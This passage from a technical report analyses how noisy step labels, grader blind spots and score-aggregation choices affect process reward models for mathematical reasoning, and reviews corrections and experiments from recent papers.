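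Lightman and colleagues noticed a slight bias of this kind, but it had little effect on their results. Choosing solutions by the product of their step scores gave a right answer on 78.2% of test problems, compared with 77.6% for the minimum. The bias matters only when the competing solutions differ in length.

A model can also raise its score by leaving steps out. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Deleting the third step raises the product of the scores from 0.45 to 0.65 if the other scores stay the same, whether or not the argument needed that step. The geometric mean rises only from 0.82 to 0.87. In practice, the PRM scores the shortened solution again and may give it lower scores because of the gap.

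To measure the overall effect, Zheng took sets of 32 solutions to the same problem and replaced one with a copy of another, leaving out one step. On average across seven scoring models and two problem sets, this changed the chosen solution 9.6 percentage points more often with the product than with the geometric mean. For a newer PRM from Qwen, the difference was one or two points and could be due to chance. On the unedited sets, that PRM chose about the same number of right answers with either method.

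Taking the minimum removes the length penalty in the table only because every correct step there has the same score, whereas real scores vary. If each correct step has an independent 2% chance of a very low score, 18% of correct ten-step solutions and 55% of correct 40-step ones will contain at least one such score. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that averaging the step scores worked better than taking the minimum when selecting training data, and attributes this to the minimum's sensitivity to a single badly scored step.

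Averages have the opposite weakness, because each error counts for less in a longer solution. In the table, the geometric mean is only slightly lower for a flawed 40-step solution (0.94) than for a correct one (0.97). *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) therefore uses the minimum, on the "weakest link" principle that one error invalidates a proof. The ordinary mean did slightly better in its tests, but those tests count right final answers, so they may favour a method that gives a high score to a solution with a wrong step.

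According to *CoLD* (2025), PRMs also tend to give longer steps higher scores, regardless of whether the steps are correct. This length bias is separate from the one caused by how the scores are combined. When the scores are multiplied, the two biases together would favour a solution that packs the same reasoning into a few long steps.

### Random mistakes and blind spots

More data helps only against random mistakes, but with enough of it a PRM can become more accurate than the people who trained it. Suppose graders miss a certain kind of error 30% of the time, at random. Among 100 steps with this error, they might mark about 20 to 40 as correct, but among 10,000 the share will be very close to 30%. The PRM's score for such steps then settles near 0.30, so a developer who rejects everything below 0.5 would catch all of these errors, although each grader caught only 70%.

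This averaging takes extra labels. For steps that are correct half the time, a developer whose graders have these error rates needs about twice as many labels as one with perfect graders to estimate q equally well.

If graders miss an error 90% of the time because it looks like a familiar theorem, more labels from the same graders only bring the reward model's score for that step closer to 0.90. The model then ranks the wrong step above any ordinary step with less than a 90% chance of being correct. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking can stay correct when error rates vary, but their main condition is that graders err most on items whose true label is most uncertain. This error doesn't meet that condition, because the step is certainly wrong and graders still usually miss it.

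The overall miss rate can hide such a blind spot. If graders miss 18 of 20 errors of this kind and 12 of 80 others, their overall miss rate is still 30%.

Automatic labelling can create blind spots too. One common method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a model continue from a step several times and checks whether it reaches the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) counted a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations succeeded. If each continuation from a wrong step has a 25% chance of fixing the error and reaching the right answer, this rule labels the step correct 90% of the time. With 16 continuations, that rises to 99%.

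*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a process reward model trained on such labels gave a score of 0.89 to a step that treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37.

### How one wrong position spreads

A first-error label sets the labels of several steps at once. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write out the usual training objective. If the first error is at step j and the PRM gives step t the score r_t, training maximizes:

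log r_1 + log r_2 + … + log r_(j−1) + log(1 − r_j)

Every step before j counts as correct and step j counts as incorrect. The objective leaves out the steps after j, whereas Uesato and colleagues labelled them all incorrect. The table shows how a mistake in a ten-step solution spreads under each rule.

| True first error | Grader's answer | If later steps count as incorrect | If later steps are left out |
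|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | No error | 7 wrong labels | 1 wrong label, and 6 later steps count as correct |
| Step 4 | Step 8 | 4 wrong labels | 1 wrong label, and 4 later steps get labels they shouldn't have |
| Step 4 | Step 2 | 2 wrong labels | 1 wrong label, and steps 3 and 4 lose theirs |
| None | Step 2 | 9 wrong labels | 1 wrong label, and 8 correct steps lose theirs |

Leaving out the later steps limits the damage from false alarms but discards some data. It helps less with misses, because the PRM then trains on steps that rest on an error as if they were sound.

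Labelling every step after the first reported error as incorrect also makes false alarms more common toward the end of a solution. With a false-alarm rate of 3% per step, the PRM's target score is 0.97 for the first step of a correct solution but only 0.74 for the tenth, because a false alarm on any earlier step also marks the tenth as incorrect. Multiplying all ten scores would count the same false alarms repeatedly and give 0.19. The last score is a better summary because it already covers the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend the last score for PRMs trained by Monte Carlo estimation, whose scores also depend on one another. For PRMs trained on human labels, they recommend the product or minimum.

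### Noise in the training updates

Wrong labels also make training less steady. Each label pushes the PRM's parameters in some direction, and this push is called a gradient. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, calculate its average squared size when every label has the same probability η of being flipped, in either direction:

- With clean labels, it is proportional to q(1 − q).
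- With flipped labels, it is proportional to (1 − 4η)q(1 − q) + η.

Suppose η is 10%. For a step with q = 0.5, both expressions equal 0.25, so the flips make no difference. For a step with q = 0.99, the flips raise the value from about 0.01 to 0.11. Almost all the added noise therefore comes from steps whose correctness should be obvious, where clean labels would barely change the model.

This result relies on strong simplifications. Li and colleagues treat the PRM as a simple logistic regression and evaluate the gradient at the parameters that would be ideal for clean labels. At that point, part of the added gradient is a steady pull toward the squeezed scores, not random noise. The result also assumes that graders mislabel wrong and correct steps at the same rate, which human graders don't. With separate rates, the same calculation gives a noise contribution of *a* for a step that is certainly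 wrong and *b* for one that is certainly correct. In the earlier example, the 100 wrong steps would contribute slightly more noise than the 900 correct ones (100 × 0.30 = 30, compared with 900 × 0.03 = 27).

Li and colleagues also give an upper bound on the PRM's remaining error. One part of the bound shrinks with more labelled steps, and another shrinks with more training updates but grows when gradients are noisy. When the second part dominates, adding data without adding updates helps very little. Random labelling mistakes can still average out as the dataset grows, because in a single pass through the data, more labels also mean more updates.

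### Corrections and what they assume

If a developer knows both error rates, the squeeze is easy to undo by solving the formula for q:

q = (score − a) / (1 − a − b)

*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) describes a correction of this type, which changes a trained model's outputs. In the example, correct steps would go from 0.97 to 1 and ordinary errors from 0.30 to 0, so the product of the step scores would no longer penalize length. The correction needs accurate error rates, though. If a developer assumed a false-alarm rate of 2% when it was actually 3%, the correct 40-step solution would still score only 0.55.

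Other methods correct the penalty during training. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) gives a standard version. With the rates used here, the penalty for a "wrong" label would be 1.45 times the usual penalty for "wrong" minus 0.45 times the usual penalty for "correct". A "correct" label gets a similar but smaller adjustment, and on average the graders' mistakes cancel out. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues call this backward correction in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016). Their forward correction leaves the model's output as r but compares the label with a + (1 − a − b)r. Forward correction worked better in their experiments on images and film reviews.

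All of these corrections assume that the error rates are known and depend only on whether a step is correct. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) notes that either assumption can fail. If the rates vary from item to item, the correction needs separate rates for each item (*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, 2021), and nobody has those rates for step labels.

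Patrini and colleagues show how to estimate the rates without any true labels, provided that some items certainly belong to each class. One could then estimate the miss rate from the lowest scores a PRM gives. But if graders miss 15% of most kinds of error and 90% of one kind, the estimate will be about 15%, and the correction will barely help with the kind they usually miss.

Soft labels record the share of graders who accept a step. Using them means assuming that a split vote reflects real uncertainty or random mistakes. They vary less than single grades but squeeze the scores just as much, because the average share is still a + (1 − a − b)q. A majority vote squeezes the scores less if graders' mistakes are independent. Zhang and colleagues compared hard and soft labels from Monte Carlo estimation and also preferred hard ones. They argue that a step's correctness isn't a matter of degree,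 and that scores below 1 for sound steps make it harder for a PRM to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

Developers can also discard disputed items, assuming that two labellers seldom make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if Monte Carlo estimation and an AI judge placed the error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. With two independent graders at the rates used here, discarding disputed steps would remove 42% of the ordinary errors from the PRM's training data but only 6% of the correct steps.

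Xie and colleagues use the PRM to correct its own training labels. When its score differs from a label by more than a threshold, they replace the label with the score and train again. This assumes that most labels are right, so a large difference is more likely to come from a wrong label than a wrong score.

The next table applies these methods to the running example. It assumes that graders' mistakes are independent within each kind of step and that the PRM reaches its target exactly. The last row uses a threshold of 0.3, the first that Xie and colleagues used.

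| Method | Correct step | Ordinary error | Error graders usually miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Known average rates | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Soft labels from three graders | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Majority of three graders | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Discarding steps on which two graders disagree | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Replacing disputed labels once | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

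Most of the methods improve the scores of ordinary errors, but none lowers the score of the error that graders usually miss. The last three methods raise it because they treat the few graders who notice the error as mistaken.

A developer who discovers the blind spot, perhaps by planting such errors, could use a separate miss rate of 90% for the steps it affects. But the expected scores of right and wrong steps would then differ by only 0.07, instead of 0.67. If those steps were evenly split between right and wrong, estimating q equally well would take more than 20 times as many labels. Having someone who can see the error regrade those steps would probably be cheaper.

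## Experiments on reward models trained with noisy labels

The formulas in the last section assume a flexible model and unlimited data. Real PRMs have limited flexibility and data, so researchers have to train them on wrong labels and measure how much worse they get. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K to do this.

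### Random flips in PRM800K

Lee and colleagues compared two PRMs and two ORMs, with one discriminative and one generative model in each pair. The discriminative models read a solution and output only scores. The generative models write out a check of the solution that ends with a verdict, and their score is the probability they give to a positive verdict.

The discriminative PRM learned directly from the step labels. The generative PRM learned by imitating checks written by a larger model, QwQ-32B. The researchers kept a check only if its verdicts matched the labels at every step up to the first error. They trained the ORMs on a single label per solution, which recorded whether the graders had marked every step as correct, so even the ORMs depended on human step grading in this part of the study.

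To add noise, the researchers picked a share of the solutions and flipped each step label in them with a fixed probability. Flipping 20% of the labels in half of the solutions corrupts 10% of all labels. The PRMs then classified solutions to GSM8K problems by whether the final answer was right, with any score above 0.5 counting as right. The researchers measured F1, which is high only if a model produces few false positives and few false negatives.

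The discriminative PRM was highly sensitive to the flips, while the generative PRM was more robust. Flipping both labels at the same rate leaves 0.5 as the right cut-off, and the flips should average out with enough data, but a PRM trained on limited data has scores that scatter around their targets. If 20% of all labels are flipped, the target for a sound step drops from 1 to 0.8, so a smaller deviation is enough to push the score below 0.5. Lee and colleagues also scored each solution by its lowest step, so a correct solution could be rejected because one step was scored too low.

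The researchers cite work on memorization to explain the generative PRM's robustness. If a language model already knows many public math problems, random labels may do it little harm and can even prevent overfitting. The filter seems a likelier explanation. If noise flips each label with 10% probability, about 41% of correct five-step solutions will have at least one sound step labeled as an error. If QwQ-32B wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps at random, it will seldom reject the same step whose label was flipped, so only about 4% of the checks that survive the filter would report a false error. This assumes that the researchers flipped the labels before filtering the checks.

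### Right answers after a wrong step

Lee and colleagues also looked at the 521 solutions in ProcessBench (15.3% of its 3,400) that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Both PRMs were particularly bad at recognizing that these answers were right. Increasing the base model's size from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters helped the ORMs but made the PRMs worse.

The researchers call these solutions "aha" chains and treat them as cases where a model recovers from its mistake. They argue that PRMs miss the recovery because their training stops at the first error. That may be true of real recoveries, but the test doesn't separate them from solutions that never fix the error. The solution at the start of this report that divides by x − 2 would count as an "aha" chain, although it never corrects that step. The solutions are also short, averaging fewer than nine steps, and 420 of the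 521 come from the two Olympiad-level sets, where flawed arguments for right answers are common.

A PRM that gives a low score to a solution with a correct final answer may have found an error in the reasoning. The test counts this as a mistake because it checks only the final answer. The larger PRMs may have done worse because they were better at finding errors.

To test whether the ORMs did well just by recognizing memorized answers, the researchers kept each solution's final step but replaced the earlier ones with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' performance dropped significantly, and the larger ORMs' dropped more, so they must have been using the reasoning too.

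### How errors grow with length

Lee and colleagues prove that a PRM's error grows with the number of steps if its step scores are multiplied together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the error in the logarithm of the final score is the sum of the errors at each step. For a solution with T steps, they show that

average squared error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ)T

Here σ² is the average variance of the error at a step. Errors at nearby steps can partly cancel, by an amount limited by the term 2kρ, where k is how far apart two such steps can be and ρ is how strongly their errors can offset each other. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero, and with σ = 0.1 the typical error in the logarithm is at least 0.3 after nine steps, which puts the score off by a factor of about 1.35. After 100 steps it is at least 1, a factor of about 2.7.

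The corresponding result for ORMs doesn't depend on T, partly because the researchers assume that the variance of an ORM's error doesn't grow with length, although a long argument is presumably also harder to judge as a whole. They also assume that a right answer implies right steps, which is false for the 521 solutions above.

Their experiments give the theory mixed support. They trained all four models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with step labels from an AI model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The PRMs' F1 fell more steeply than the ORMs' as solutions got longer. They also tested whether a reward model's advantage over majority voting was smaller in subjects with longer solutions. It was for the generative PRM, with a correlation of −0.61, but the discriminative PRM showed practically no relationship, with a correlation of −0.06.

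When four reward models chose among 16 answers to each MMLU-Pro question, the generative ORM picked a correct answer 70.0% of the time, the discriminative PRM 65.6%, the discriminative ORM 65.4% and the generative PRM 64.3%. Majority voting reached 57.2%. In mathematics, with human labels, the discriminative PRM had beaten the discriminative ORM overall. Noisier labels could explain why it lost that advantage on MMLU-Pro, but the subjects and the length of the solutions also changed.

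The filter that protects the generative PRM from noise also handicaps it by removing long solutions, but this loss seems to explain little of the nearly six-point accuracy gap between it and the generative ORM. A check of a long solution is more likely to be removed because it has more verdicts that must all match the labels. The filter kept only 28% of the generative PRM's checks, compared with 51% for the generative ORM. In engineering, it kept only 13.5% of the PRM's checks. When the researchers relaxed the filter to keep 45.5% of the PRM's checks, accuracy rose by just 0.6 points.

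Lee and colleagues recommend a discriminative PRM for short solutions with clean labels and an ORM when labels are noisy. Using an ORM makes sense wherever a program can check the final answer, since the ORM then needs no step labels. But it would not catch a wrong step in a solution that reaches the right answer.

### Human labels against automatic ones

The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K beat five public PRMs on ProcessBench. Scores on that test are also F1, here the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first wrong step, and the share of error-free solutions it accepts. F1 stays low if either accuracy is low.

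That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label quality, because the public PRMs also differed in their base models and the solutions they were trained on. The table below includes only PRMs built on versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Xie and colleagues report the first and last scores.

| Source of the step labels | Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation (Xie and colleagues) | 128,000 solutions, about 1 million steps | 30.4 |
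| Human graders, PRM800K (Zheng and colleagues) | About 800,000 steps | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo estimation and an AI judge, where both agree (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.5 million samples | 73.5 |

A PRM trained on human labels scored 26 points higher than one trained on plain Monte Carlo labels for a similar number of steps. The Monte Carlo PRM should have had one advantage, because it was trained on solutions by Qwen models, which also wrote many of the solutions in ProcessBench. PRM800K's solutions came from a single OpenAI model. But Lightman and colleagues deliberately chose solutions with wrong answers for PRM800K, so the PRM trained on it probably had more errors to learn from.

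Label quality still seems to explain much of the gap between human and automatic data. Xie and colleagues compared Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set, and the two matched on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. Three public PRMs with Monte Carlo labels also scored between 26.6 and 31.5, so the low score isn't limited to one dataset. *SCAN* (2025), which describes another method for cleaning such labels, also attributes the gap to label noise.

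The last row shows that automatic labels can produce a better PRM than human labels, but not that they are more accurate. Zhang and colleagues had far more data, and their judge was a stronger model, so training on its labels could pass some of its ability to the PRM. A fair test of label quality would label the same solutions both ways and train the same base model on each set of labels.

### Gains from correcting labels

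Relabelling experiments come closer to that test because they keep the solutions the same and change only the labels. Xie and colleagues corrected their Monte Carlo labels in two stages. They first used an AI judge to look for continuations that reached the right answer by explicitly correcting the step being labelled, and counted those as failures. They then repeatedly replaced disputed labels with the PRM's own scores, as described in the previous section. The table averages the results over ProcessBench's four problem sets.

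| Labels | First errors found | Error-free solutions accepted | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Monte Carlo labels | 20% | 71% | 30.4 |
| After the first stage | 35% | 72% | 44.3 |
| After both stages | 47% | 74% | 57.4 |

(The accuracies in the middle row imply an F1 of about 47, so the reported 44.3 may be slightly too low.)

Nearly all of the improvement is in finding errors. This fits the noisy-target formula, since the original labels contained many misses, and misses raise the scores of wrong steps.

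With the models that Xie and colleagues used for training, the first stage raised the labels' agreement with human labels only from 66.5% to 69.3%, yet the PRM's F1 rose by 14 points. The corrections all changed passes to failures, so they were concentrated on the examples from which a PRM learns what an error looks like. A small change in overall label accuracy can evidently improve a PRM a lot if it affects the labels that mark errors.

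The final PRM scored 57.4, roughly matching the one trained on PRM800K, but it found only about a third of the first errors in the Olympiad-level sets. The second stage relies on the PRM's own scores, so it can't add information missing from both the PRM and its labels.

Better error detection also made less difference when the PRMs were used to choose answers. Given eight solutions to each problem in four sets, the PRM trained on the original labels chose a right answer 71.5% of the time, while the solution model's default answer was right 72.7% of the time. The two stages raised the PRM's figure to 74.7% and then 75.9%, about the same as majority voting (75.8%). F1 rose by 27 points but the share of right answers rose by only about four, partly because this test gives full credit for a flawed solution with a right answer.

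Lee and colleagues found even smaller gains from relabelling on MMLU-Pro. They replaced about 60% of the step labels with labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The discriminative PRM's accuracy with 16 answers rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, and the generative PRM's from 64.3% to 64.8%. Many of the new labels may have matched the old ones, so the small gains don't show that label errors are harmless.

Developers can also keep the labels and choose which solutions to train on. Li and colleagues did this with 565,096 solutions to problems involving images, whose Monte Carlo labels pass a step if any of 16 continuations succeeds. They compared three subsets, each containing a quarter of the solutions:

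| Subset | Steps labelled wrong | Average share of successful continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.6% | 0.86 |
| Fewest successful continuations | 12.6% | 0.60 |
| Mixture of correct and wrong steps | 11.0% | 0.72 |

The mixed subset produced the best PRM and the random one the worst. The second subset had slightly more wrong steps than the mixed one, but many of its steps were labeled correct only because a few continuations happened to reach the right answer. This suggests that unreliable positive labels do harm, and that having too few wrong steps can do more harm. When Li and colleagues selected data for both mixture and reliability, a PRM trained on a tenth of the data performed as well as one trained on the full dataset.

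Labels from formal verification avoid most of the noise. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, had two language models write solutions in formal languages and used verification software to label 40,000 steps, half correct and half wrong. They trained PRMs on these labels and tested them on ProcessBench, where solutions are written in ordinary language. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for a PRM based on Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for one based on Qwen 2.5 7B.

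These gains are relative to the same models without any PRM training, so they show that accurate formal labels are useful, but not how much their accuracy contributes. Flipping some of the 40,000 labels and training again could measure that. This would be a cleaner experiment than flipping labels in PRM800K, which already contains an unknown number of human mistakes.

Developers often filter labels without measuring what the filter adds. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept only solutions on which Monte Carlo labels and an AI judge agreed about every step. To limit the damage from bad PRM scores, they also counted step scores during training only if running the code had already confirmed that the whole solution worked.

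### Why random flips are a poor imitation of human mistakes

Neither random flips nor Monte Carlo labels reproduce the mistakes people make. The grader from the start of this report misses 30% of wrong steps and flags 2% of correct ones. Given 1,000 steps, 50 of them wrong, this grader produces 34 wrong labels by missing 15 wrong steps and flagging 19 correct ones. Randomly flipping 3.4% of the labels also produces about 34 wrong labels, but on average only about 2 are missed wrong steps and the other 32 are flagged correct steps.

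| | Human grader | Random flips |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps labelled correct | 15 | 2 |
| Correct steps labelled wrong | 19 | 32 |

Random flips leave 48 of the 50 real errors correctly labelled, so an experiment that uses them mostly measures the effect of false alarms. If misses do more damage, as Xie and colleagues' results suggest, the experiment will understate the harm.

It will also understate the harm from graders consistently missing certain kinds of error, which more data can't average out. A generative PRM's filter may not help either, because the model that writes the checks could miss the same errors, and its checks would then match the wrong labels.

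In other ways, random flips are more harmful than human mistakes. They affect obvious steps as often as difficult ones, and a flipped label on an obvious step disrupts training the most. Graders' mistakes cluster on hard solutions, where the PRM's predictions would be uncertain anyway. Some of their apparent mistakes are also defensible judgments about how much a step must explain, and learning those might do no harm.

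Data from existing projects could answer some of these questions. Uesato and colleagues discarded labels from four graders. Training one PRM with those labels and another without them, on the same amount of data, would show how much real grading mistakes harm a PRM. ProcessBench's separate judgments would allow a similar comparison between a PRM trained on the first grader's label for each solution and one trained on the final label.

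### When the test labels are wrong

The test sets in these experiments can have wrong labels too. When graders miss an error, a verifier (a PRM or any other model that checks solutions) loses points for finding it.

Suppose a test contains 100 solutions labelled as flawed and 100 labelled as error-free, but ten of the supposedly error-free solutions contain an error that every grader missed. The table shows how three verifiers would score if they raised no false alarms and located errors correctly.

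| Verifier | Flawed solutions caught, out of 110 | F1 with the graders' labels | F1 with the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 110 | 94.7 | 100 |
| Catches 90% of all errors | 99 | 90.5 | 94.7 |
| Catches 90% of the errors graders found and none that they missed | 90 | 94.7 | 90.0 |

The third verifier is the worst of the three, but it ties with the perfect one because it misses the same errors the graders missed. More generally, if a share m of the solutions labelled error-free contain errors, a perfect verifier scores 2(1 − m)/(2 − m). At m = 2%, that is 99 out of 100. The missing point hardly matters when the verifiers being compared score 30 or 57, but it matters much more once the best ones score in the nineties.

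ProcessBench gives only a hint about how large m might be. Its graders rarely passed solutions with wrong answers. Those they did pass were mostly for Olympiad-level problems, and Zheng and colleagues discarded them. If the graders also missed errors in solutions with right answers, those misses would still be in the dataset, and they may well be more common.

The same problem affects the comparison between human and automatic labels. People labelled both PRM800K and ProcessBench, probably with some of the same grading habits. A PRM that learned those habits from PRM800K would score higher on ProcessBench as a result, so part of its lead over the Monte Carlo PRM may reflect agreement with graders rather than accuracy. Testing on final answers, as Lee and colleagues did, avoids this bias but penalizes PRMs for detecting real errors in solutions that reach the right answer.

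Experts can audit a test set by reviewing the cases where a strong verifier disagrees with its labels, as Huang and colleagues did for proofs that had received full marks. If a good verifier's objections to a step-label benchmark were justified as often as in that review, more than half of the steps counted as its false alarms would contain real errors.

Reviewing only the solutions where a verifier disagrees with the labels would favour that verifier. The labels would be corrected where its objections were right, but errors that both it and the graders missed would remain. An audit should therefore use several different verifiers and include a random sample of solutions on which they all agree with the labels. The reviewers should also see some objections known to be false, because a confident explanation can persuade an expert that a correct solution contains an error.
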